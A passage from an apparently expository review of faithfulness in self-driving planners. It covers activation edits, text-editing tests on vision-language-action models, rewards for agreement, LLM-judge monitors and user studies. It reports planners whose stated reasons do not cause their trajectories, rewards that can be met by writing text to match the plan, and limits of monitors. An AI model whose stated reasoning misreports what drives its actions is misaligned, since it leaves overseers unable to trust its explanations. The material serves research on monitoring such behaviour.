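A probe can find a prediction that the policy never uses, so Jeon and colleagues also edited the internal activity. They took the probe weights $w_l^s$ for a chosen square *l* at each of the future times *s*, and added them to the network's internal numbers $g_o$ for another car:

$$g_o' = g_o+\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} w_l^s$$

Here *S* is the set of future times, and α controls the strength of the edit. The edit makes the network's activity resemble what it would be if the car were heading for square *l*. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a second probe reads the ego vehicle's planned positions from a later layer.

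In some scenes, the researchers edited the prediction so that the other car would get in the ego vehicle's way, and checked whether the plan adapted. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved. They also tested SMART, an imitation-trained model that predicts trajectories for several vehicles:

| Policy | Plan adapted to the edited prediction | Plan improved after a correction |
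|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| PPO | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy, because the researchers changed only the representation of another car and the ego vehicle's plan often changed with it. For the PPO policy, the plan changed in 37 of 58 cases.

The PPO policy's plan slowed down in 9 of the 16 cases where the edit should have made it do so. The failures also matter for reliability, because slowing down for a car that is about to close the gap is the most important response in a merge. The perfect record after corrections covers only five cases, and a method that worked 55 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five about once in 20 attempts.

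The edits could also have moved the plan simply by disturbing the network. To check this, the researchers tried random squares in a few scenes. Sometimes the plan stayed the same, and in one case it became a zigzag. They did not count how often random edits produced an apparent success, so it is hard to say how far the success rate of 37 out of 58 exceeds chance.

The table also reports the plan that the second probe read from the network, not the car's motion. To test whether the prediction controls the driving, researchers would have to keep the edit in place while the policy keeps driving in the simulator. In a merge, they could make the network represent the green car as closing the gap, hold the simulated green car at a steady speed, and see whether the ego vehicle waits.

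## Tests of planners that state their decisions in words

Vision-language-action models write a sentence about their decision before they output a trajectory, so engineers can replace the sentence and see whether the trajectory changes. This is easier than editing a network's internal activity, which requires a probe and may disturb the network in unintended ways.

### From a written reason to a trajectory

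NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) describes a widely studied planner that states its decisions in words. The planner uses images from four cameras over the last 0.4 seconds, the car's recent motion, and optional text such as a navigation instruction. A language network with 8.2 billion parameters writes a short reason, such as "slow down because the car ahead is merging". A second network, with 2.3 billion parameters, then generates 64 positions for the car over the next 6.4 seconds.

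With *o* for the observations, *z* for the text and *a* for the trajectory, the planner works in two steps:

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(z\mid o)\;\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

The last factor contains *o* as well as *z*, so the trajectory network can use the images directly and ignore the text, even though the text comes first.

Other planners connect the text to the path differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for small movements. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the important objects and the right action, then compresses the result into a single "planning token" for a separate trajectory network. In MindDrive, the language network picks a speed token, which selects one of several candidate trajectories. *ORION* (2025) claims "surprising interpretability" based on example scenes in which the text and the path agree, but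 the planner could produce the same agreement if the text had no influence on the path.

### Rewards for agreement

Developers usually start by training these models to imitate recorded driving with written reasons attached, then continue with reinforcement learning. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation. The planner produces several outputs for the same scene, and training makes each output more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average:

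$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A reward that measures only the driving does not penalise text that fails to match it. NVIDIA's sample configuration for further training of Alpamayo 1.5, for example, has one term that penalises leaving the road and another that penalises distance from the recorded path. Some developers therefore add a reward for agreement between the text and the driving, such as the one described earlier that gives Alpamayo-R1 a point when the written intention matches the trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* lists two later systems with similar rewards.

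Suppose that a planner produces four outputs for one scene, and the only reward is 1 for agreement:

| Text | Trajectory | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down" | Slows down | 1 | +1 |
| "Slow down" | Keeps speed | 0 | −1 |
| "Keep speed" | Keeps speed | 1 | +1 |
| "Keep speed" | Slows down | 0 | −1 |

Training makes both matching pairs of text and trajectory more likely. The planner could learn to drive as it has written, or it could learn to predict its own trajectory and write a sentence that matches. Either would earn the full reward, but the text would cause the driving only in the first case.

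### Which Alpamayo releases had this training

Sources differ on whether Alpamayo was trained with reinforcement learning, partly because NVIDIA renamed the model. The 2025 paper on Alpamayo-R1 describes reinforcement learning. NVIDIA released a model under that name in December 2025 and renamed it Alpamayo 1 a month later, but its model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), does not mention reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) compares the versions and lists reinforcement learning for Alpamayo 1.5 but not for Alpamayo 1. The larger Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, was also trained with reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

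The released Alpamayo 1 therefore probably learned by imitation alone, although the lack of any mention of reinforcement learning on its card does not prove this. The Alpamayo-R1 paper reports that reinforcement learning improved reasoning quality by 45 per cent and agreement between reasoning and action by 37 per cent. The card for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats both figures with a note to update them for the 10-billion-parameter model, so they were not measured on that release.

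Comparing the two releases does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. According to NVIDIA's model cards, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer language network and learned from 3 million written reasons instead of 700,000. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes the later reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two.

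### Editing the reasons of four planners

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, ORION and both Alpamayo models. They let each planner write its reasoning, edited the text, and generated a new trajectory from the same images with the same random seed. They made five kinds of edit:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- swapping in the decision from another scene
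- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"
- negating the decision with a fixed template, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on because the path is clear

A planner might react to any change of wording, whatever it means. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

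$$\Delta=D(a_{\text{edited}},a_{\text{original}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrased}},a_{\text{original}})$$

Here *D* is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If reversing the decision moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 metres.

For scale, the researchers also blanked the camera images, which moved the trajectories by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. These are the effects of the edits as percentages of that change:

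| Planner and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

DriveLM supplied 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV supplied 349. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to deleting their text than to changing its meaning. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning but barely to deletion. Alpamayo 1 responded strongly only to rewriting the decision.

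Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasoning and action is weak. For Alpamayo 1.5, this conclusion depends on using the effect of blanking every camera, a drastic change, as the comparison. Rewriting the model's stated decision moved the end of its trajectory 2.1 metres further than paraphrasing it did, which would be more than half the width of a lane if the movement were sideways. But the measure doesn't separate sideways movement from movement along the road, or show whether the trajectory moved in the direction that the new text called for.

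### Erasing the object that the text names

The researchers also tested whether the text depends on the scene. They used image-editing software to erase the object that each planner had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadows and reflections in every frame. The planner then wrote a new reason and planned a new trajectory. The test excluded ORION and covered 425 objects across the other three planners.

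The new text consistently stopped mentioning the erased object. This is encouraging, because a planner that wrote stock phrases would probably have kept mentioning it in some scenes. However, the trajectories did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

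Erasing an object can change the text and the trajectory separately, so even a perfect match between the two changes would not show that one caused the other. Erasing objects that the text did not mention would also help. If the trajectory changed just as much, the objects named in the text would be no better a guide to what affected the trajectory than any others in view.

### Stated left, driven right

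In a simpler test, Manalu and colleagues left the text and the images alone. They took every scene in which the planner stated that it would move left or right, and checked which side the end of its trajectory was on:

| Planner and dataset | Followed the stated direction | Distance between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not reported |
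| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Both Alpamayo models did no better than chance. AutoVLA scored almost as well on PhysicalAI-AV as on DriveLM, so the dataset is not the main reason. However, each planner was scored only on scenes where it stated a direction, so the scenes differ between planners. AutoVLA's endpoints are typically 7 metres apart, about two lane widths, which suggests that many of its statements were about turns. Alpamayo's statements are often about nudging around an obstacle, which requires moving a metre or two sideways.

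For such small movements, the endpoint can be misleading. *Drive the Thoughts* describes a scene in which Alpamayo 1.5 planned to nudge left around a rubbish bin while the road bent right. The trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but it moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The endpoint test would count this as a contradiction. The endpoint can also miss a nudge if the car has returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the 6.4 seconds.

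Road curves alone probably don't explain the result for Alpamayo 1.5. If its stated nudges had moved the car 1.5 metres each way, the typical endpoints of the two groups should still have been about 3 metres apart, provided the road bent left and right equally often in both. The 46 per cent may be too low, but the test provides no evidence that Alpamayo's stated direction predicts where the car goes.

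### Why agreement and influence come apart

AutoVLA followed its stated direction but hardly responded to the meaning of edited text, and Alpamayo 1.5 did the reverse. A small calculation shows how both can happen. Let *t* be +1 if the text reads "left" and −1 if it reads "right", let *s* be the same for the direction that the images favour, and let the planned sideways movement in metres be

$$m=w\,t+(1-w)\,s$$

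where *w* is the weight on the text. One planner has *w* = 0 and always writes the direction that the images favour. Its text and its trajectory agree every time, but reversing the text changes nothing. Another has *w* = 0.2 and writes the favoured direction only half the time. Reversing its text always moves the trajectory by 0.4 metres, but never far enough to change sides, so text and trajectory agree in only half of the scenes.

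AutoVLA may resemble the first planner. It also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn. Alpamayo 1.5 may resemble the second planner, and may also follow its own text better on speed than on direction, which the endpoint test would not detect.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split for speed. They ran ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, in scenes with a single pedestrian, stopped car, traffic light or stop sign. ORION's stated speed decision agreed with its planned speed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 47 per cent close to crossing pedestrians and to 13 per cent at 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking the lane. Part of that drop occurred because the car braked early and was already crawling while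 the stated decision was still to brake.

The researchers then replaced the text. Of the texts they wrote for ORION, the only one that made it brake more than usual was an instruction to accelerate. They also took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another run:

| Text given to ORION | Moments at which the planned distance shrank | Average change over 3 s |
|---|---|---|
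| ORION's own braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected ORION's trajectory, but not through its meaning. An engineer who only deleted the text and saw the plan change could wrongly conclude that the reasons stated in it determine the plan.

The meaning of the inserted text did affect Alpamayo 1.5's plans. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about a car by 0.39 metres, while text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the text about a car, the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds.

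This influence can be dangerous, because a planner that acts on its stated reasons also acts on mistaken ones. Nguyen and colleagues placed real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane, and it stopped every time when it used its own text. NVIDIA trained the model on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues expect that unfamiliar simulator images made it rely more on the text than it normally would.

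### Commit2Drive

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the stated decision determine the trajectory. In their planner, Commit2Drive, the language network picks "stop", "slow down", "keep speed" or "speed up". It also sets a target, which is a stopping distance for "stop" and a final speed for the other three. It can pick only decisions that are safe and legal given what the planner has detected, such as a red light. A lookup table converts the decision, the target and the current speed into a code for the network that plans the speed.

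The code alone would not be enough. A recording contains only one decision for each scene, so a network can learn the right trajectory from the images and ignore the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated what the car would have done under the other decisions. The recordings come from the CARLA simulator, where an automated expert did the driving. The researchers kept the expert's path and changed only the speed along it. If the expert held a steady 10 metres per second, the training data would contain these versions:

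| Decision | Speed after 3 s | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 m/s | 30 m |
| Speed up | 11.5 m/s | 32.6 m |
| Slow down | 7 m/s | 24.8 m |
| Stop | 0 m/s | about 12 m |

All four versions share the same images, so only the decision determines which trajectory the network should produce. The software discards versions that break a traffic rule or hit another road user. It checks for collisions using the other cars' recorded movements, so those cars cannot react. In a merge, it could therefore rule out speeding up into a gap that the green driver would have widened.

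For each remaining decision *k*, training reduces

$$3\,\lVert a_k-\bar a_k\rVert_1+\max\big(0,\ 0.3-\rho_k(a_k)\big)+\big|\Theta(a_k)-\theta_k\big|$$

where $a_k$ is the planned trajectory and $\bar a_k$ the one in the training data, $\rho_k$ measures how far the plan is inside the range of speeds that counts as decision *k*, $\Theta$ reads the target from the plan, and $\theta_k$ is the stated target. At 10 metres per second, a plan counts as "slow down" if it ends below 9. A plan that ends at 8.9 is inside that range by only 0.1, so the second term is 0.2. If the stated target is 7, the third term is 1.9.

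In closed-loop tests, Commit2Drive, which builds on MindDrive, had a say-do gap of 1.8 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent for MindDrive. Commit2Drive's figure comes from only ten routes, and MindDrive's may come from a different set. The difference was similarly large on recorded validation data, where the gaps were 0.4 per cent for Commit2Drive and 66.4 per cent for MindDrive.

MindDrive's gap also partly reflects fine distinctions between speed decisions. When Zhang and colleagues checked only whether the decision was to yield, by stopping or slowing down, MindDrive's gap fell to 19.8 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for Commit2Drive. MindDrive was also trained on poor examples, as the speed labels in its training data matched the automated expert's next action only 40 per cent of the time.

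The more informative test was to force the decision to a different value. Commit2Drive's trajectory then followed the new decision at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 30 per cent for MindDrive. On 86 per cent of frames, all seven of MindDrive's candidate trajectories amounted to the same decision, so its speed tokens offered little real choice. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Commit2Drive without the calculated alternatives, its say-do gap rose from 2 to 25 per cent. Removing the lookup table or the special training terms increased the gap by less.

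The stated decision is therefore a cause of the planned trajectory. Because of replanning, it is a much poorer guide to what the car does next, with a say-exec gap of 52.4 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for MindDrive. A planner can have a small say-exec gap without a small say-do gap. SimLingo, an earlier planner, had a say-exec gap of only 21 per cent but a say-do gap of 49.3 per cent.

Commit2Drive's four decisions all concern speed. Its path follows the navigation command, so it never states whether to change lane or which car to merge behind. The tests don't show whether the same training would work for those decisions. They also don't explain why the language network produced "slow down", so an engineer can trust that this decision shaped the plan and still not know which car prompted it.

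### The Pinocchio critic

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) wanted the reasons to be consistent as well as the decision. They first had an annotator compare Alpamayo's reasoning on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not evidence of better explanations.

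They then trained a planner that writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it outputs a trajectory. A separate network called Pinocchio checks five links: from the images to the description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the decision, and from both the justification and the decision to the trajectory. For each link, it estimates the probability $c_i$ that the two parts are consistent. The reward is

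$$r=-\text{ADE}+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\ln c_i$$

plus a term for correct formatting, where ADE is the average distance in metres from the human driver's trajectory. A link that Pinocchio rates at 0.9 costs the planner 0.1, and one that it rates at 0.1 costs 2.3. One bad link can therefore outweigh a sizeable improvement in the trajectory.

The researchers tested the planner on about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

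| Training | All five links consistent | Distance from human trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for trajectory only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward from a general-purpose judge | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Compared with the trajectory-only reward, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points but made the trajectories about 4 per cent less accurate. It only slightly outperformed the general-purpose judge, a language model that compares the planner's reasoning with an expert's. That judge was better at keeping the scene description true to the images.

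Google's Gemini model supplied Pinocchio's training labels and scored the final results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini scores well. The measure isn't arbitrary, though, because Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the link.

Foutter and colleagues also had Gemini add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Every planner gave the right reason and responded accordingly in fewer than one scene in ten. Their own planner did so in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement, is about five scenes against three.

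The researchers prove that, given a perfect judge, a planner that computes its actions from its written steps would pass all five checks. They acknowledge that a planner could pass every check while computing its trajectory another way, which the agreement reward described earlier also allows.

### Checking the text while the car drives

Engineers can also leave the planner as it is and raise an alarm when its text and trajectory disagree. *Drive the Thoughts* tests this on 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from real drives. Annotators first judged whether each reason was true to the scene, safe and logical. Only 100 met all three criteria, and most of the other 50 mentioned something that was not there or that the images did not support. In 26 of those 100, the trajectory did not match the text.

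The monitor uses a language model as a judge to compare the text with the trajectory. The best judges confused bends in the road with sideways manoeuvres when they received only the planned positions. Adding the car's position relative to its lane helped every judge. The best version, using Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms in the 74 consistent cases. Without the lane data, the same judge caught 18 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms.

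Alpamayo plans ten times a second, which is too fast for most judges to check every plan. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was nearly as accurate as Claude, typically took 3.75 seconds per check. A model that outputs only a score took a tenth of a second, but it raised 22 false alarms. Waiting for two alarms in a row would remove many false alarms. When a small judge did this, the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 58 to 88 per cent, but the share of mismatches it caught fell from 88 to 60 per cent.

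### Is partly faithful reasoning still useful?

People who find stated reasons useful can argue that the text is valuable even when it doesn't cause the driving, as long as mismatches between text and trajectory tend to come before unsafe driving. The monitoring study supports this. Annotators rated 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories unsafe (27 per cent), compared with 2 of the 74 matched ones (3 per cent). The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, while a simple rule based on a two-second distance to other road users flagged 4 and raised more false alarms. A stricter comparison would give the same language model the trajectory and lane data without the text, to measure how much the text adds.

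The text can also help with debugging. On one empty road in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four of Nguyen and colleagues' trials while writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When they replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time, so the false text had correctly pointed to the fault. Similar text from ORION could have led an engineer to the wrong fault, because shuffling ORION's words made no difference.

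The text is much weaker as a safety alarm. The best monitor also flagged 18 of the 91 safe trajectories, so nearly three quarters of its alarms were for safe plans. The researchers chose varied scenes, and unsafe plans would be far rarer in ordinary driving. If 1 plan in 10,000 were unsafe and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be for an unsafe plan. Engineers could use such alarms to choose recordings to review, but the car could not stop for every alarm.

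Merging is a particularly hard case. Annotators rated as reliable 61 of 75 reasons for keeping the lane, but only 16 of 42 for changing lane, 6 of 13 for looking for a gap and 3 of 8 for yielding. The monitor also can't verify "merge behind the blue car", because it receives no data on other cars' positions.

A crash investigator needs to establish what caused one particular manoeuvre. If the planner had written "waiting for the green car to pass", the investigator could replace that sentence with "the gap is clear" and rerun the planner, then restore the sentence, erase the green car from the images and rerun it again. The car would need to have stored its camera images, its recent motion, the exact model version and the random seed, because the same inputs can otherwise produce a different trajectory.

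## Studies of how people understand explanations of driving

The crash investigator's method of changing one thing and rerunning the planner can also produce explanations automatically. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program called CEMA that restarts a drive from shortly before a manoeuvre and simulates many ways it could have continued. CEMA then looks for what distinguishes the simulations with the manoeuvre from those without it, and puts the strongest causes into words.

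### One lane change and a hundred simulated futures

In the main example, another car cuts in front of the ego vehicle and slows down to turn right, and the ego vehicle moves to the left lane. If a passenger asks why, CEMA's first answer is that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why that is faster, the answer is that the other car will be slower, and the answer to a further question mentions its right turn. CEMA words its answers using fixed grammar rules rather than a language model, which could invent a cause. However, the researchers had to translate each question into code by hand.

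To find causes in the surrounding traffic, CEMA goes back far enough to erase both the lane change and the ego vehicle's previous action, then simulates 100 futures. Suppose they turn out like this:

| Car ahead | Ego vehicle | Futures | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows to turn right | Changes lane | 54 | 12 s |
| Slows to turn right | Stays in lane | 6 | 18 s |
| Keeps its speed | Changes lane | 4 | 12 s |
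| Keeps its speed | Stays in lane | 36 | 11 s |

CEMA describes each future by yes-or-no features, such as whether the car ahead slowed down, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from them. Here the ego vehicle changed lane in 90 per cent of the futures in which the car ahead slowed and in 10 per cent of the others. If this were the only feature, its weight would be

$$\ln\frac{54/6}{4/36}=\ln 81\approx 4.4$$

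If a distant lorry's acceleration had no effect on the ego vehicle, it would get a weight near zero, so the explanation would leave it out.

CEMA finds the purpose of the lane change by comparing average rewards, including the time to the goal, with and without it. The explanation depends on where the simulation restarts, which for this comparison is immediately before the manoeuvre. If the car ahead is already slowing by then, only the first two rows apply, and changing lane saves 6 seconds. With all four rows, the average would be 12 seconds either way, because the ego vehicle mostly stays in lane when staying is fast, and CEMA would no longer find this purpose.

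The causes CEMA identifies in the traffic are also only correlations across the simulated futures. One of its features is whether the other car is slower than the ego vehicle, measured partly during and after the manoeuvre. If the ego vehicle speeds up after changing lane, the other car's lower relative speed is partly a result of the lane change. An engineer could check for a causal effect by forcing the car ahead to keep its speed in every simulated future and counting the lane changes that remain.

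Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenes, and the causes it identified agreed with explanations from the planner's designers. They then expanded the lane-change scene to 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant, and CEMA still found the most important causes.

### From search-based planners to learned policies

Most planners that researchers have explained in this way choose actions by search or by rules, not with a trained network. CEMA's test planner, IGP2, predicts where other cars are heading, simulates sequences of manoeuvres such as "change left" and "continue", and picks the sequence with the best average reward. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier program that took its causes directly from the records of that search, which a merging policy trained with PPO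 does not have.

CEMA needs only a way to simulate the traffic and the planner, and its designers expect it to work with a trained policy too. Merging policies come with a simulator, and PPO gives a probability for each action, so repeated runs would vary. Each run would use the real policy, so the results would show which changes in the traffic correlate with changes in the policy's behaviour.

The purpose CEMA states would be less reliable for a trained policy. IGP2 calculates the time to the goal for its options and prefers the faster ones, so saving time is a real part of its decision. A trained policy might merge only because it has reached a certain point on the ramp. Merging there would still usually save time, so CEMA would give the reason "to decrease the time to the goal" in both cases. If dense traffic in the simulator is always slow, CEMA also could not distinguish a response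 to speed from a response to spacing. The simulated drivers need attention too, because IGP2's search moves other cars along paths chosen in advance, while the outcome of a dense merge often depends on how the green driver reacts.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called AXIS, which tests causes more directly. A language model sends up to ten queries to a simulator, for example to remove a vehicle or force it to turn. If the ego vehicle stays in its lane when the car ahead is removed, that is better evidence than a correlation that the car caused the lane change. AXIS should work with any trained policy that has a simulator, but its tests, too, used vehicles controlled by tree search.

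### What people prefer and what they trust

Researchers need different tests to measure how highly people rate an explanation (preference), how willing they are to rely on the car (trust), whether they can say what the car will do next (prediction), and whether they can identify the situations in which it goes wrong (fault-finding). A passenger may like the explanation "to save time" and trust the car more because of it, but still not know whether the car would force its way into a 15-metre gap.

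CEMA's user study measured preference and trust. Fifty-four people first watched short animations of driving and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated explanations for two of the four scenes on a five-point scale. For each scene, the pool contained 5 explanations from CEMA and 25 of the best human ones. Human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When CEMA's explanations were not highlighted, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant.

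Half of the raters answered nine questions about trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. This difference can't be attributed to CEMA, because everyone read human explanations too. Gyevnar and colleagues also found that people who gave CEMA's explanations higher ratings trusted self-driving cars more, but people who already trust such cars may rate the explanations more generously. The largest difference between the two groups was in agreement that self-driving cars' decisions are predictable, which averaged 3.10 before the explanations and 3.33 after them, though the researchers did not ask anyone to predict a decision.

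Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, compared kinds of explanation. They had 54 people watch animations from 14 scenes, including one in which a car turns right and stops at a crossing. Participants explained the car's actions by its goal (purpose), by what influenced it (mechanism), and by what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (counterfactual). For the crossing, these explanations might be "to keep the pedestrians safe", "because two pedestrians were waiting" and "without pedestrians, it would have driven on". Another 382 people then each rated 13 explanations of one scene.

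Raters scored explanations written in response to the purpose and mechanism prompts slightly higher than counterfactual ones. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions, whichever prompt the writer had answered. Telling the writers that the car was self-driving made no difference to the ratings. Counterfactual explanations may have scored lower because their prompt asked for changes to the scene, while the raters judged how well each answer explained what the car had done.

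The raters also scored whether each explanation let them judge when to trust the car, and references to goals were again the best predictor. But these scores are people's opinions of their own judgement. They also can't measure faithfulness, because the animated cars had no planner whose reasons the explanations could match. The researchers leave open whether explanations of purpose help people predict what a car will do. They cite earlier experiments in which counterfactual explanations improved prediction of simpler systems, such as a program that judges whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Counterfactual explanations, which people liked least here, could therefore be the most useful kind for some tasks.

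### Causal and heuristic explanations of lane changes

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) tested only people's preferences in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Their method changes a factor in the situation, such as the time to collision, and checks whether the policy would choose a different action. If half of the alternative values change the action, the factor scores 0.5. The score is halved if the action changes only when one other factor is changed too. This part of the method needs only the policy's output for each situation, so it could also be used on a network with few inputs, although the number of combinations grows quickly.

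The researchers showed 189 people three clips of a simulated highway car, controlled by a policy for a Markov decision process. After a manoeuvre, participants ranked seven explanations of it. Four came from the causal method and explained the manoeuvre by factors in the situation, by rewards, by transition probabilities or by the value of future situations. The other three came from older heuristic methods and covered the first three types. For each of those three types, people preferred the causal explanation.

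The researchers' example suggests another reason for this result. The heuristic explanation of a move to the right was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in that lane was 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People may have preferred the extra information, regardless of the method used to produce it. In the study of purpose and mechanism, raters also gave longer explanations higher scores. Content mattered as well as method, since people ranked the heuristic explanation based on the situation above the causal explanations based on rewards or transition probabilities. Reward bars may therefore be unpopular with passengers even if they help engineers.

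### Predicting the next action and finding a planted fault

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) directly tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's next action. Participants watched an agent whose pattern of behaviour they did not know and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked any errors in it, and predicted the action again. The odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times as high with the new method's explanations as with two other kinds of explanation or no explanation. People might improve on a second attempt without any help, so the comparisons with other explanations are more convincing than the comparison with none.

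The AXIS experiments also measured prediction, in ten driving scenarios, but with a language model in place of the human user. The model chose the correct next action 53 per cent of the time without an explanation, and 45 to 73 per cent of the time with explanations from AXIS, depending on which language model had written them. The scores are consistent with about 22 questions per model, so the best result is roughly 16 correct answers. For each question, the researchers used the explanation that had scored best across the rounds of queries, which makes AXIS look better than it would in use. Language models may also need different explanations than people do. This one often gave lower scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, which a passenger would have little need for.

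In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) had people look for a fault in a highway planner trained by deep Q-learning. The car normally drove sensibly, but once it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, a second policy took over and tried to hit other cars. Participants had to work out what triggered the change.

Eight of the 13 participants, all graduate students, used ASQ-IT, which finds video clips that match a description. They chose conditions from menus, such as the car's lane and its position relative to other cars at the start and end of the clip. The software translated these conditions into a logical formula and searched recorded driving. The other five participants watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users and one of the other five named the exact trigger.

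With so few people, this is weak evidence that ASQ-IT works better. If the tool made no difference, at least four of the five successful participants would still be in the larger group about 32 per cent of the time. The participants' behaviour is more informative. ASQ-IT users could test a guess by requesting clips in which the car was above another car but in a different lane. Three of the five people with preselected clips had considered the correct trigger but dropped it for a vaguer one, and some complained that they could not find clips to test their ideas.

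This method doesn't explain why the car acts as it does, but it helped some people find out when the car was dangerous. The planted fault was unusually obvious because the car suddenly began to chase other vehicles. A merging policy that judges gaps by traffic speed would look normal in most clips, and users would need a menu option for spacing to discover the problem. The earlier user study of decision trees instead tested whether people could calculate a policy's output by hand.

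### Trust when the car or its explanation is wrong

The rise in trust in CEMA's study is good only if the car is reliable. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their answer. They switched 48 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong, so the explanations may have helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. For one group of participants, the rates were 76.7 and 73.3 per cent, so their trust hardly depended on whether the AI was right. These figures do not show how much of the switching the explanations caused, since a suggestion without an explanation can also change people's minds.

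Explanations can also change people's opinion of the driving. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that errors in a car's explanations made people less comfortable relying on it and less confident in its driving ability, even though the driving was the same. If the effect works in reverse, a convincing explanation could make people overrate a car that merges badly. This risk would be especially high for planners whose written reasons do not determine their trajectories, because their explanations could stay convincing while the driving got worse.

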